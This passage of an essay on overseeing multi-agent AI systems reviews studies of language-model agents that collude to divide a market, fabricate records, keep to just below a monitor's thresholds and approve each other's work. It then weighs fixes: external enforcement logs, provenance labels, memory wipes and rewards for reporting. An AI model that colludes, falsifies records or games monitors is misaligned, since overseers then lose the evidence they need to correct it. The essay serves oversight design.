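The procedure depends on records that agents cannot change and an overseer who can act on those records. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested external rules in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, the firms chose how much of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product.

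The researchers compared three arrangements, running each 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, a program outside the agents looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. It recorded every action in a log that allowed additions but no changes.

| Arrangement | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
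|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| External enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The ban alone made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more on average with it than without it. The external program fined firms 427 times and imposed at least one sanction in 81 of its 90 runs.

This is good evidence for enforcement, but it does not isolate the log's effect, because the researchers tested the rules, penalties and log together. The program also looked for some of the same market patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms may have learned to stay below its thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

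For false records there is a further limitation. The market supplied the program with accurate figures for what each firm produced, and agents that fabricate records would try to deprive an overseer of such figures. The researchers' condition for deterrence shows why this matters:

p × S ≥ gain

Here p is the chance that evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the colluder's loss from it. If collusion gains 100 and p is 0.1, S must be at least 1,000 for the expected loss to match the gain. If false records reduce p to 0.01, S must be at least 10,000.

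Giving reviewers better evidence may work where penalties fail. Cahyono fined agents for accepting work without the complete log and told them why. Pairs on GPT-6-Luna then colluded in 19% of rounds, but pairs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still did so in 82% and pairs on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 86%. In another set of runs, Cahyono planted faulty work and removed the message limit that had blocked complete logs. The agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases on GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 on DeepSeek and two of 45 on Gemini. In the payment example, the company could let the reviewing agent read the execution log. This would help an agent that had been cutting corners, but not necessarily one that wanted to deceive the manager.

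### Labels that stay with a claim

Jiao and colleagues also measured how often a correct warning disappears when one agent summarises it for another. GPT-4o correctly identified the weak source in 97 of 100 scenarios when asked about it directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut that number to three.

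The researchers then gave four weaker OpenAI models a correct label in a fixed format. The models presented none of 400 poorly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller version, in which each claim passes between agents with its source, evidence, support status and history. This version does not check whether the claim is true. A colluding agent could attach a false label, so ordinary software would have to set the label from the execution log.

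### Identity and sanctions

A company that runs all its agents can give each one a cryptographic key and keep its saved states. This is harder when other organisations' agents join the work. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. Overseers have less direct control at each step, and their report lists agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

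Even a verified identity does not make a sanction effective. Cahyono replaced one member of each colluding pair but kept the reward, and collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs on GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 on Gemini and all 15 on DeepSeek. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, collusion ended in every pair. An overseer can wipe agents' memories, a remedy no competition authority has, but should save a copy first because the memories are evidence.

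### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often break cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. They propose similar immunity for AI agents, with larger rewards for earlier reports.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested rewards on ten simulated agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. Each agent paid a deposit on joining. An agent that reported its group before any damage occurred received the other members' deposits. Reporting required a second deposit, which the agent would lose if the report proved false. The system kept reporters anonymous so their partners could not retaliate.

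Both the reward and anonymity reduced collusion. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised the collusion rate of agents on ChatGPT-5.4 from 53% to 67%. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised the rate for agents on DeepSeek from 63% to 85%. More than half the agents colluded under the full scheme at those deposits, and those on DeepSeek stopped only when the deposit reached about 2,000.

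The second deposit deters false accusations only if the overseer is good at rejecting them. Suppose an agent falsely accuses k others, and the overseer believes it with probability p. If all deposits equal D, the accuser gains kD if the overseer believes it and loses D otherwise. The accusation pays on average if

p × kD > (1 − p) × D, or p > 1/(k + 1)

With one accused agent, p must exceed one half, but with four it need only exceed one fifth, so accusations against more agents need stricter checks. Liu and colleagues assume that the overseer almost never believes a false report, because it waits to see whether the accused agents behave as described. If agents are accused of making false records, the overseer could check the accusation against an independent record.

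Such rewards may not motivate agents outside a game with stated payoffs. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, and that an agent may not recognise its own conduct as collusion.

The need for some incentive to report may grow as developers train agents in teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose agents share one reward for the team's result. During training, the share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But the reviewers were copies of the same model as the agents they reviewed and shared their reward, so an overseer should not treat their approvals as independent. At least 99% of the agents refused to sign a doctored safety report, yet they became less likely to tell humans about planned takeovers and cyberattacks. The researchers suggest this may be partly because training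 never rewarded reporting. An agent that refuses to sign keeps one false record out of the set, but the overseer may still not learn that anyone asked for it.

### Cost, privacy and honest cooperation

Some steps of the procedure take far more resources than others. Software can trace arrows through every record, but reruns repeat the work and investigations take people's time. In the base-rate example, the company would have to investigate about 109 groups to find nine that colluded.

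Privacy limits what an overseer can collect, since agents' messages may contain customers' data or another company's secrets. Tracing doesn't require a full transcript. For the payment repair, the execution log could hold only the job number, the time, a fingerprint of the code and the result. He and Yu describe how software could show a recipient whether a claim has support without revealing protected evidence. Questioning agents and investigating intent would still require the messages, so a company might keep them sealed until another check gives a reason to open them.

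If the company suspended every flagged group, it would stop about 100 honest groups along with the nine colluding ones. The program described by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues escalated gradually, with 303 warnings and only 12 suspensions. An overseer could similarly respond to an alert with a rerun, and restrict a group only after finding a false record.

Some companies may prefer to prevent collusion by limiting what agents can say to each other. Idowu and colleagues caution that this also obstructs legitimate teamwork and can make it harder for agents to report collusion. Such a limit can even cause collusion, as it did for Cahyono's agents.
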